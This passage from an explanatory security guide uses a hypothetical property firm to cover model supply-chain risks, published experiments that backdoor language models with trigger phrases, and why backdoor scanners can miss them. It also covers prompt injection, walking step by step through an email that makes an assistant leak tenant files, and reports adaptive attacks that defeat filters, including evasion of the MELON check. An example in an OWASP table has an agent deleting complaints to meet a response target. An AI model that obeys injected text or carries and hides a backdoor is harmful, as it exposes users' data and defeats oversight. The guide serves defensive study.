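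Adding or removing one record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an attacker who sees the output learns almost nothing about whether the record was there. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee is very weak.

ε is called the privacy budget because each release uses up part of it. Suppose Tarnwick wants to publish how many tenants are behind on rent. It can protect each tenant by adding random noise to the count, and with the standard method the average error is 1/ε. If the firm uses a budget of 1 on this single figure, the published count is off by about one tenant on average. If it divides the same budget equally among ten such figures, each gets 0.1 and is off by about ten on average. If 40 of the firm's 500 tenants are behind on rent, an error of ten is a quarter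 of the true count.

To train a language model this way, developers cap how much each example can change the weights in one step, then add noise to the combined change. The agencies warn that this reduces accuracy and that privacy techniques can require a lot of computing power. Accuracy tends to fall more with small datasets because the same amount of noise is spread over fewer examples. A step that averages 1,000 examples is 100 times noisier than one that averages 100,000.

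A buyer should also ask what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single emails at ε = 0.5, with δ at zero, a tenant who has sent 20 emails is protected only at ε = 10, where the factor is about 22,000. The guarantee applies only to training, so it does not protect a record that the application looks up and puts in the prompt.

### Protecting data in use

Abugharbia and colleagues recommend enforcing access rights in the retrieval system instead of relying on the model to decide who may see what, because users can often get a model to ignore its instructions. Each stored passage carries a list of the people who may read it. Before the model receives any text, the system removes any passages the user may not read, so the model cannot leak them.

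The retrieval system has to check the permissions of the person making the request, such as the tenant whose email the assistant is answering, because the assistant itself can usually open everything. The database's copy of those permissions also needs to stay current. If it was made in January and a manager loses access to a folder in March, the assistant will still show her the contents.

Most retrieval systems also store an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A thief who copies the embeddings and has the same embedding software can test guesses about the text by embedding each guess and looking for a close match. For example, the embedding of "Flat 12 is three months behind" will be very close to a stored embedding if a passage says so. Staff may treat embeddings as harmless because the numbers look meaningless. Embeddings need the same access controls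 as the documents, and a firm that deletes a document should delete its embedding as well.

Abugharbia and colleagues also point out that someone who reads a company's prompts can learn its internal procedures and its customers' personal details. They recommend asking any outside provider whether it keeps customers' data or trains on it and, if it promises not to, how it keeps the data out of its logs. Investigators need some logs after an incident, so deleting everything immediately would be a mistake. One compromise is to keep the record of the assistant's actions for a year and the full text of its conversations for a few weeks.

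The agencies also say that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. If the assistant summarises a public price list and a confidential arrears report, the summary is confidential. This is a sensible default because nobody can easily tell which source a given phrase came from. But a model fine-tuned on confidential records could repeat them in any answer, so if the rule were applied strictly, every answer would be confidential, even one about opening hours. A firm can avoid this by keeping confidential data out of training.

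### What Tarnwick should do first

Tarnwick should start by replacing its fine-tuned model. Its engineers can go back to the original weights, fine-tune them on masked records if the assistant still needs fine-tuning, and use retrieval to supply current facts. They should then delete the old model and its copies. This takes a few days and removes most of the personal data that an attacker could extract. Differential privacy would be a poor first choice because the firm has too little data to offset the added noise and no specialist to choose the settings.

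The firm should next enforce tenants' and employees' access rights in the retrieval system, since a mistake there could expose the whole archive to anyone who writes a persuasive email. At the same time, it should stop the system from using incoming mail as a source on payments or policy.

Only two or three people should be able to change the training records, and they should record each change in a signed ledger so that the firm can trace a bad record to the models trained on it. A firm this size can use a short file of hashes as the ledger and keep a copy with its accountant.

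## Checking models obtained from others: backdoor experiments, file formats and signatures

If Tarnwick goes back to the original weights, it still has to trust files that somebody else made. Those files could run a hidden program on its server when an engineer loads them. Someone could have altered the weights after the developer published them. The developer could also have trained a backdoor into the model, either deliberately or by unknowingly using poisoned data. A safe file format stops most hidden programs and a signature reveals tampering, but no known check reliably finds a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer signed the release.

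### Files that run code

Developers have often distributed models in pickle, a format the Python programming language uses to save objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object. One kind of instruction makes Python call a function named in the file, with inputs the file also supplies. Programmers need this to restore complicated objects, but an attacker can name a function that runs system commands. Python then runs the attacker's command while loading the file, before anyone uses the model.

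The safetensors format has no such instructions. The file starts with a header that lists each block of weights with its name, number type, shape and position in the file, and the rest of the file is plain numbers. The loading program reads the header, checks that the positions are valid and copies the numbers into memory. Opening the file therefore can't call a function unless the loading program has a flaw. The format doesn't protect against backdoors, because backdoored weights are also plain numbers.

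A download often includes more than weights. In spring 2026, attackers copied the description of a new OpenAI model into a repository with a similar name on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that they told users to start the model with a script, which downloaded password-stealing malware. A safe weight format would not have protected anyone who ran the script. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although the attackers may have inflated that number to make it look trustworthy.

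An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the chat template, which arranges a conversation into the text that the model receives. GGUF, a format that many people use to run models on their own computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes how a tampered template can add hidden instructions whenever a user's message contains a trigger phrase, without any change to the weights.

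Templates can also launch malware. Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a Japanese news report, describes two models that an attacker uploaded in mid-November 2026. Both files contained malware after the model data, but nothing in them could run it. On 26 November the attacker updated the chat templates, and applications that loaded the new version ran the malware.

File scanners look for known malware and calls to dangerous functions. They can miss a dangerous function that isn't on their list, code that a script downloads later, and an update that arrives after the scan. The attackers who imitated OpenAI kept their command on a public website, so they could switch malware without changing the repository. Tarnwick should therefore choose safetensors files, refuse any script it doesn't need, and download one fixed version instead of accepting updates automatically.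 It should also first load any new model in a sandbox with no network access.

### Signing a model

A developer can sign a whole release at once, and a user can check it in a few minutes:

1. The developer computes a hash of every file in the release, including the chat template, settings and scripts.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, along with the model's name and version.
3. It signs the manifest with its private key.
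4. The user checks the signature with the developer's public key, recomputes every hash and compares the results with the manifest.
5. The user's software loads the model only if every file matches and there are no extra files.

One signature is enough because an altered file will not match the signed manifest. The software has to reject extra files because an attacker could leave every listed file intact and add a malicious script. Tarnwick should run the check on the server each time the model loads, in case someone has replaced a file since the last check. It should also get the public key from somewhere other than the download page, which an attacker might control.

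In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built a verifier of this kind and tested it on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a large open-weight model. The verifier accepted the original release and rejected a copy they had backdoored. They warn that some new designs store part of what a model has learned in separate memory files, which a supplier could replace without changing the rest of the model. The manifest has to cover those files too and tie them to the right model.

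A model with a valid signature can still contain a backdoor. The attackers who imitated OpenAI could have produced a valid signature with their own key, so users also need to check whose key was used. An old release keeps its valid signature even after a flaw is discovered in it.

A developer's signature also stops matching when someone changes the model. If a volunteer compresses the weights to run on a smaller computer, the user has to trust the volunteer as well as the developer. Tarnwick's own fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the firm should sign its finished version and record which release it started from.

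### Backdoors in altered weights

In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and described the experiment in *How abliterated models can get you pwned*. The researchers needed only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When they ran the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, the trigger phrase caused it to leak the project's credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to its services.

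The attack takes few resources and is particularly worrying for an agent that reads outsiders' messages. If Tarnwick's assistant ran on such a model, anyone who knew the phrase could include it in a repair request.

ProjectDiscovery draws attention to "abliterated" models, which someone has edited to remove their ability to refuse requests. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under that term. Many people download them without checking what else the uploader changed. Any edited model carries the same risk, including one fine-tuned for an ordinary task.

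Fogel and colleagues, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, hid a backdoor in a less obvious part of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model uses short sequences of tokens to look up learned values in a large table, and a small set of additional weights controls how those values affect the rest of the model. The researchers changed only these additional weights, 32.8 million out of 176 billion (0.019%), to make the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present.

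They altered two copies of the model and tested each on a different set of harmful requests worded to get around refusals. The table shows how often the model complied.

| Model and input | 115 HarmBench requests | 50 AdvBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

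Without the trigger, the altered models behaved almost exactly like the original. One of them answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, while the original answered 87, a difference that could easily be chance.

To find out how such a backdoor works, Fogel and colleagues built a tiny model with a similar memory. Their backdoor succeeded on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger. When they replaced the values the model looked up in its table with those from a clean copy, success fell to 0.15%, so the attack depended on the memory. But they also reached 90.3% success without changing any value in the table, so checking the table alone is not enough.

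Microsoft's researchers needed to change even less. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that they implanted a backdoor by altering fewer than ten rarely active neurons (small units of the model's calculation), with no retraining. In one example, a change of date caused an agent to download and run an attacker's program, so nobody had to send it a trigger phrase. Microsoft has not seen criminals use the technique, which requires access to the stored weights. An attacker could get that access by breaking into a company's storage, so models it trains itself are also at risk.

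### How well detection works

A user who has the original weights can compare them with the suspect copy, number by number. Microsoft recommends doing this before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, whereas the implanted neurons show up as large changes in a few places. If, for example, fine-tuning has changed most groups of weights by about 1% but eight groups have changed by 300%, those eight need an explanation.

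Comparing a model with the original is less useful when the attacker has trained the backdoor in by fine-tuning, because the changes may be as widespread as those from legitimate fine-tuning. For example, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a 2025 blog post, plots the difference between a coding model's original first layer and the backdoored version, but nobody could tell from the plot what the change did. If the original developer planted the backdoor, there is no clean copy to compare with.

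Other detectors try to find a backdoor without an original model to compare against. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced a scanner for open-weight language models. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text and picks out suspicious phrases. It then tests whether each phrase makes the model focus on it unusually strongly and give much less varied answers. Finally, it produces a ranked list of possible triggers.

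Microsoft says its scanner rarely raises false alarms. *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, and that Microsoft does not claim it finds every kind. An attacker who knows this could choose a backdoor with varied outputs.

An attacker could also use a topic as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes how a researcher there put the same backdoor, triggered by a topic, in five open-weight models. The models recognised the topic from many small cues, so there was no single phrase for a scanner to find. The researcher found this kind of trigger harder to train, because a model can learn the wrong cue.

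Detectors do worst against attackers who design attacks to evade them. BadBone, an attack on image models, keeps its backdoor inactive until the victim adapts the model to a new task. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) reports that the trigger worked about 0.1% of the time before adaptation in one test, the same as in a clean model, and close to 99% of the time afterwards on standard image tests. Researchers tried six published defences. Two rated all six poisoned models clean, and a third caught the larger models but missed most of the others. One defence suppressed the backdoor but damaged the model too much to be useful.

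*Taught Well Learned Ill*, presented at a 2025 conference, applies the same idea to distillation. It describes a backdoor that stays dormant in the model a user downloads and becomes active in a smaller model trained to imitate it, even when the training data is clean. Users should therefore scan the smaller model as well as the download, although the scanner may miss the active backdoor too.

The value of a clean scan depends on how many backdoored models the scanner catches. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it flags 90 bad ones and 999 good ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. A model that passes has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad, which is a useful improvement on 1 in 1,000. But if attackers learn to evade the scanner and it catches only 10% of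 backdoored models, that chance is about 1 in 1,100, almost the same as before the scan.

### Provenance before behaviour

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint advice on managing the risks of open-weight models. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, they tell organisations to "establish provenance before behavior". An organisation should first use a cryptographic signature to confirm that it has the file the developer published, and then test what the model does. If there is no signature, it should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

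The order makes sense because test results apply only to the model tested. If Tarnwick relies on a published safety test but downloads a copy that a stranger has merged with another model, the results may not apply to that copy. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance. They recommend watching for new vulnerabilities and changes to the repository after deployment. They also recommend keeping controls outside the model, such as input filters, that staff can update quickly.

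This is expert advice, and following it still means trusting the original developer. Researchers at F5 Labs, part of another security company, point out that most developers of open-weight models do not disclose their training data.

An AI bill of materials helps an organisation keep track of all this by listing what each system in the asset inventory described earlier is made from. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, recommends that every AI project document where its models came from and which datasets it used. A useful version for Tarnwick could fit on one page.

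| What to record | When the firm would need it |
|---|---|
| The base model's exact version, manifest and signer | The developer withdraws a release |
| Anyone who converted, merged or compressed the model | A hub bans an uploader |
| The fine-tuning data, with its ledger hash | Staff discover a poisoned record |
| The chat template and settings, with their hashes | An update changes them |
| The software that loads and runs the model | Researchers report a flaw in it |

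With such a list, Tarnwick could find out in minutes whether a newly reported problem affects it. But the list is only as accurate as what suppliers disclose, and a backdoor will not appear on it. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) therefore calls for independent auditors of AI models and common standards for provenance. Semgrep, a security company, argues that the industry has no tools that can reliably detect tampering.

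### Do open weights make users less safe?

Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes Guillaume Princen, a senior executive at Anthropic, as saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". The provider of a closed model can monitor its use, block attacks and update safeguards for every customer at once. A firm that downloads a model has to do this work itself, and it may get a copy that someone has tampered with. Tarnwick has no security team, so this is a serious argument against running its own model.

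On the other side, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation argues that everyone can see the flaws in open models, so people can fix them. This is less convincing for backdoors, which are very hard to see even with the weights. But users of open models can at least scan the weights, compare them with an earlier release and keep using a version they have tested. Customers of a closed model normally have to trust the provider on all three.

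Customers of a hosted model also have to send it their data. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* (2026), a working draft, calls local models "somewhat safer" for this reason, but warns that they may behave maliciously if untrusted third parties trained them. Tarnwick would get only part of the safety benefit of a local model because it rents its servers.

Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work. More than 70 companies, including Microsoft and NVIDIA, cited such defensive uses in a July 2026 letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed with the claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed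 models and NVIDIA sells the chips people use to run open ones.

Much of this dispute concerns criminals who remove a model's safeguards, which endangers the public more than the firm that runs the model. For the firm, the source of the copy probably matters more than whether the weights are open. An unmodified release from an established developer is a reasonable choice if Tarnwick has checked its signature and someone maintains the server. An edited copy from an unknown uploader is a poor choice, because the firm takes on all the work of securing the model without knowing what it has downloaded.

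Since neither choice rules out a backdoor, Tarnwick should also limit what a backdoored model could do. Microsoft recommends least privilege, sandboxes, limits on outgoing network traffic and human approval of high-impact actions. If the coding agent can't read the firm's passwords or contact unknown addresses, a trigger phrase can't make it send those passwords to an attacker.

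## Securing AI applications: prompt injection experiments

Even with a clean, signed model, Tarnwick could lose its tenancy files to a single malicious email, because the assistant receives its instructions and its incoming mail as one text. Developers can make the model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, or design the application so that following them does little harm. The second approach has worked better in experiments so far, but it makes the assistant less useful.

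### Why a model confuses instructions with data

Chat applications put markers around the developer's instructions, the user's request and each document to show who wrote what, and model developers train the model to give the first two priority. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label. The model learns a tendency to obey text in certain positions, and the software doesn't enforce this. The model may therefore obey a passage in an email that reads like company policy, even though a marker labels it as an email.

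David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary program by making it check who sent a request, but the only information a language model has is the text, part of which the attacker wrote.

In a direct injection, the user types the hostile text. In an indirect injection, an attacker leaves it, without the user's knowledge, in an email, web page or file that the application will read later. Indirect injection is the bigger danger for an agent such as Tarnwick's, which reads strangers' messages all day.

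### One email, from inbox to leak

Suppose someone in Tarnwick's office types "Deal with this morning's repair emails". One of the emails comes from a stranger posing as a plumber.

1. The application fetches the emails and adds them to the prompt. The stranger's email offers an appointment, and one paragraph claims that contractors must receive the building's tenancy list before any visit.
2. The model continues the text. Everything else in the prompt concerns repairs, so sending the list looks like part of the job.
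3. The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. This one opens the tenancy files, and their contents go into the prompt.
4. A second tool call emails the list to the stranger.
5. The application carries out both calls, because the assistant's account is allowed to open files and send mail. The assistant reports that it has arranged the repair.

The attacker never logged in, and the logs contain only a file being opened and an email being sent. The theft required text from an outsider in the prompt, access to private files, and a way to send data out. Tarnwick could have prevented it by removing any one of these.

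Vague requests also helped the attacker. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted simulated tasks by how much the user left open. Some requests specified everything, some left a detail, such as an amount, to be filled in from a document, and some left the action itself open, such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list". With no defence, a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the action was open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds of request.

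### OWASP's two lists

OWASP publishes one list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models and another for agents. It replaced the 2025 edition of the first list in August 2026, and prompt injection stayed at the top. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the other nine in order: disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling.

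Several of these problems predate language models. Unbounded consumption resembles flooding a website with requests, although a few long requests to a model can also run up a large bill. Misinformation is less familiar to web developers, because an ordinary database returns a false record only if someone has stored one, while a model can generate one itself. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third.

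The ranking reflects practitioners' opinions more than recorded attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten if risks were ranked by incidents alone. OWASP says few clear cases reach public databases because security teams work hard to stop it. That may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals still found stolen passwords easier to use.

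OWASP published its list for agents in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 people and organisations contributed, including security vendors, and the reviewers included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The table gives the list's ten entries, each with an invented example and the older problem it most resembles.

| Risk | What it could look like at Tarnwick | Nearest older problem |
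|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | An email makes the assistant collect tenancy files | Confused deputy |
| Tool misuse | The assistant uses its refund tool to pay a stranger | Abuse of a legitimate function |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The assistant uses a manager's access while answering a tenant | Shared accounts |
| Supply chain | A connected tool changes after Tarnwick has approved it | Compromised software package |
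| Unexpected code execution | Words in a repair request end up as a command on the server | Command injection |
| Memory and context poisoning | The assistant saves a false bank account and uses it for months | Corrupted records |
| Insecure communication between agents | A forged message tells a payment agent that a manager has agreed | Unauthenticated messages |
| Cascading failures | One misread invoice triggers bookings, payments and letters | Faults spreading between linked systems |
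| Exploiting human trust | A confident summary persuades a manager to approve a false invoice | Phishing |
| Rogue agents | The assistant deletes complaints to meet a response target | Malicious insider |

Memory poisoning matters because deleting a hostile email doesn't end the attack. Attacks that exploit human trust are a problem for defenders who rely on human approval. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes polished explanations that led people to approve harmful actions.

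The security company Aikido says the list also introduces "least agency", the principle of giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege might allow Tarnwick's assistant to pay approved contractors, but least agency also covers whether the assistant should decide when to pay them.

### Filters and training

Most published defences try to make the model resist injected instructions or to catch those instructions before the model reads them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs for a particular defence and keeps revising. The automated attacks generated many candidate texts, scored them, kept the best and used the results to generate more. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants.

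| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Marks which text to trust, repeats the user's request, or adds a protective instruction | Above 95% |
| Training: Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96–100% |
| Filtering: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | Above 90%, but 71% for PIGuard |
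| Hidden tests: Data Sentinel, MELON | Checks the model in a way the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

On standard attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign reported 2%. The attack on MELON shows how an attacker can adapt to a defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If both runs make the same tool call, the material probably contains an injection. The attackers wrote text that told any summarising system to ignore the hidden instruction, so the harmful call appeared only in the first run.

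These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers didn't test them all the same way, and two of the 12 were designed mainly to stop users from getting harmful answers. Unlike a stranger emailing Tarnwick, the attackers also had plenty of computing power and could see the confidence scores of the filters they attacked.

Ma and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who could see only whether an injection had worked and used another model to revise each one over six rounds. Against GPT-4o-mini, the revisions raised the success rate from 0% to 28.0% with PIGuard, from 7.2% to 15.4% with Protect AI and from 12.6% to 33.4% with a filter called DataFilter. The rate was 52.4% with no defence, so the filters still stopped some attacks.

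Filters also stop agents from completing some ordinary tasks, because they remove text that the agents need. In tests on AgentDojo, PIGuard and Protect AI reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed by a quarter to a half. AgentDojo, introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024), is a set of simulated workplaces with 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attack goals. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar drop under attack. GPT-4o completed 32% of AgentDojo's tasks with a detector and 61% without one.

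Some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite information that the task needs, such as the details of a bill the user wants paid. No agent can complete such a task, whatever defence it uses, so the benchmark understates how useful agents remain under attack. This flaw doesn't affect results for tasks without injections.

A filter is still worth adding if it rarely blocks real email, because it can stop copied and careless attacks. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always reword an instruction, and against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

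### Attack rates in system cards

Developers also train their models to resist prompt injection, and some report the results in system cards, the documents on testing and safety that they publish with a model. The most useful cards give separate figures for single and repeated attack attempts, because an attacker who fails with one email can send another.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* provides a baseline from late 2025. VentureBeat took its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 card. The figures for newer models come from the Opus 5 card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

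| Model and setting | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, general test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200, or 57.1% with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8, general test | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, general test | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
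| GPT-5.6 Sol, general test | Not given | 20.0% within 15 |

The security firm Gray Swan made the general tests, but the versions used for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 may differ, which could explain part of the fall between the two. Opus 5 improved greatly on Opus 4.8 in the same test. Results also depend heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack on a coding task but often failed when it operated a graphical interface.

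Repeated attempts help an attacker, though less than simple multiplication suggests. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The measured figure was 63%, so attacks on some tasks probably failed almost every time, while attacks on others succeeded quickly. Attackers can also try many targets. If an attacker sent 15 emails to each of 1,000 firms whose assistants failed at Opus 5's rate, the attacker would compromise about 20 firms.

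OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no attack rate. None of these figures covers the open-weight model that Tarnwick runs, which could be much easier to attack.

### Design patterns for agents

An application can be safer than the model inside it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger any harmful action.

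| Pattern | Example at Tarnwick | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks one of ten fixed replies and never sees the result | Get a different reply from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model decides to read the diary and email it to the manager before it opens the diary | Change what the email contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each attachment and answers only whether it is an invoice | Get their own file mislabelled |
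| Dual LLM | One model uses the tools, and another, which has no tools, reads the emails | Supply a false detail |
| Code then execute | The model writes a short program before any email is opened | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes a customer's message before the model writes its answer from the price list | Influence which prices the model looks up |

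The first five patterns fix some or all of the agent's actions before hostile text can influence them. This prevents the tenancy leak, but an agent can't fix its actions in advance if the user says "Deal with this morning's emails". Staff would have to make narrower requests, such as "List the repairs that tenants reported today", and then choose what to do about each one.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models.

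### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns and attaches permissions to data. Suppose someone at Tarnwick asks it to tell the tenant of Flat 6 when the contractor Hale Heating can come.

1. A privileged model sees the request and no emails. It writes a short program, which serves as the trusted plan:

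```
email = latest_email(sender="Hale Heating")
date = quarantined_read("What date is offered?", email)
send_email(to=tenant("Flat 6").address, body=date)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. At the second line, a quarantined model reads the email. It has no tools and can only return text, which the privileged model never sees.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The date gets a tag showing that it came from Hale's email, while the address gets one showing that it came from Tarnwick's records.
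5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the firm's policy. Tarnwick might require every recipient's address to come from its own records, and let confidential files go only to their permitted readers.

If Hale's email contains an instruction to send out the tenancy list, the quarantined model may follow it, but the most it can do is return something other than a date. The tenant gets a strange message, but the list isn't sent.

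The tags are needed when the plan itself uses untrusted details. If an employee asks the assistant to send a file to the address given in an email, the plan correctly includes sending the file, and an attacker only has to supply the address. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the address keeps its untrusted tag after the quarantined model extracts it, so the policy can block the message. The paper also proves, for a simplified programming language, that changing untrusted data cannot affect any value the system treats as trusted.

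### CaMeL's results, costs and gaps

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Ma and colleagues also found it the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but on four of their five models it reduced the completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence. Their main tests used small, cheap models, which may explain the disagreement, because CaMeL needs a model to write a correct program before seeing any of the data.

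Other defences that restrict an agent's actions varied widely in how much they reduced its completion of ordinary tasks. DRIFT cut the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. It also uses a model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's request, and adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini raised the success rate against it from 2.6% to 6.4%. Progent limits the agent to tools that suit the request, and ROPE allows a sensitive input only if it can trace that input back to the user. Each lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points, and attacks on them succeeded in no more than 11% of cases for any kind of task. Ma and some of the same colleagues built ROPE, so its result needs an independent test.

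CaMeL is also slower. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that it doubles the number of model calls and that reading ten emails can take more than ten seconds. In the paper's internal tests, reusing known safe plans and extracting simple fields with ordinary software cut the delay by up to half. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which proposes a rival system, points out that CaMeL's plans must be written in a restricted form of Python in which the model cannot define its own functions.

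Some information can still leak through the plan's choices. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that an injection cannot add a tool call to a fixed plan, but it can produce a false answer that may change what the plan does. Suppose the quarantined model reads a tenant's file and a contractor's email to decide whether a repair is urgent, and the plan books a morning or evening visit depending on the answer. The contractor could hide an instruction in the email to answer "urgent" only if the tenant is behind on rent. The booking time would then reveal whether the tenant owes rent, even though the file never left the firm.

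Each such choice leaks one bit, so 20 of them could distinguish about a million possibilities. A system can prevent this by tagging the choice as well as the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some of these dependencies and that its retries after errors can also leak information. These gaps matter for highly confidential data, but they expose far less than an assistant that can email the whole archive.

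### Practical controls

Tarnwick probably won't build its own version of CaMeL, but it can still enforce limits outside the model, as CaMeL does. OWASP's 2026 advice is to minimise the number of tools an agent has, what each tool can do and the permissions it runs with. Tarnwick could provide a tool that replies only to the sender of the current message, instead of one that can email anyone. A tool that looks up one tenancy by number would also be safer than one that runs any database query.

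Each agent should also have its own identity, so that the firm can limit and cancel its access separately. When the assistant handles a tenant's email, the application should give it a temporary credential that opens only that tenant's file. This follows the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is reading. A second agent with a different identity could handle staff requests and never open outside mail.

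Irreversible actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients, need a person's approval. The approval screen should take the recipient, amount and attachments directly from the tool call rather than from the model's summary, which an injection can also influence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

Other software should treat a model's output as untrusted. A payment program can check that the amount is a number below a set limit and that the account belongs to an approved contractor. A website should display the model's text without running any code in it, and a database should receive it only as data. These standard web defences work because the checking program doesn't interpret language, but they can't verify that a plausible date or amount is true.

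Links can leak data even if the assistant has no email tool. An injection can make the model write an image link that includes a tenant's phone number in the web address. When a staff member opens the reply, the browser automatically requests the image, which sends the number to the attacker's server. The application should load images only from approved sites, show links only to those sites, and turn off automatic previews. The servers can enforce similar limits on the agent's network traffic.

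David C also recommends logging enough to spot failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Logging is a less reliable way for Tarnwick to detect attacks, because an attacker who guesses which open-weight model it uses can refine the attack on a private copy.

### Model Context Protocol servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. An MCP server is a program that provides tools, such as access to a calendar or an accounting system. It sends the agent's application a list of its tools with a plain-language description of each, and the application normally puts those descriptions in the prompt.

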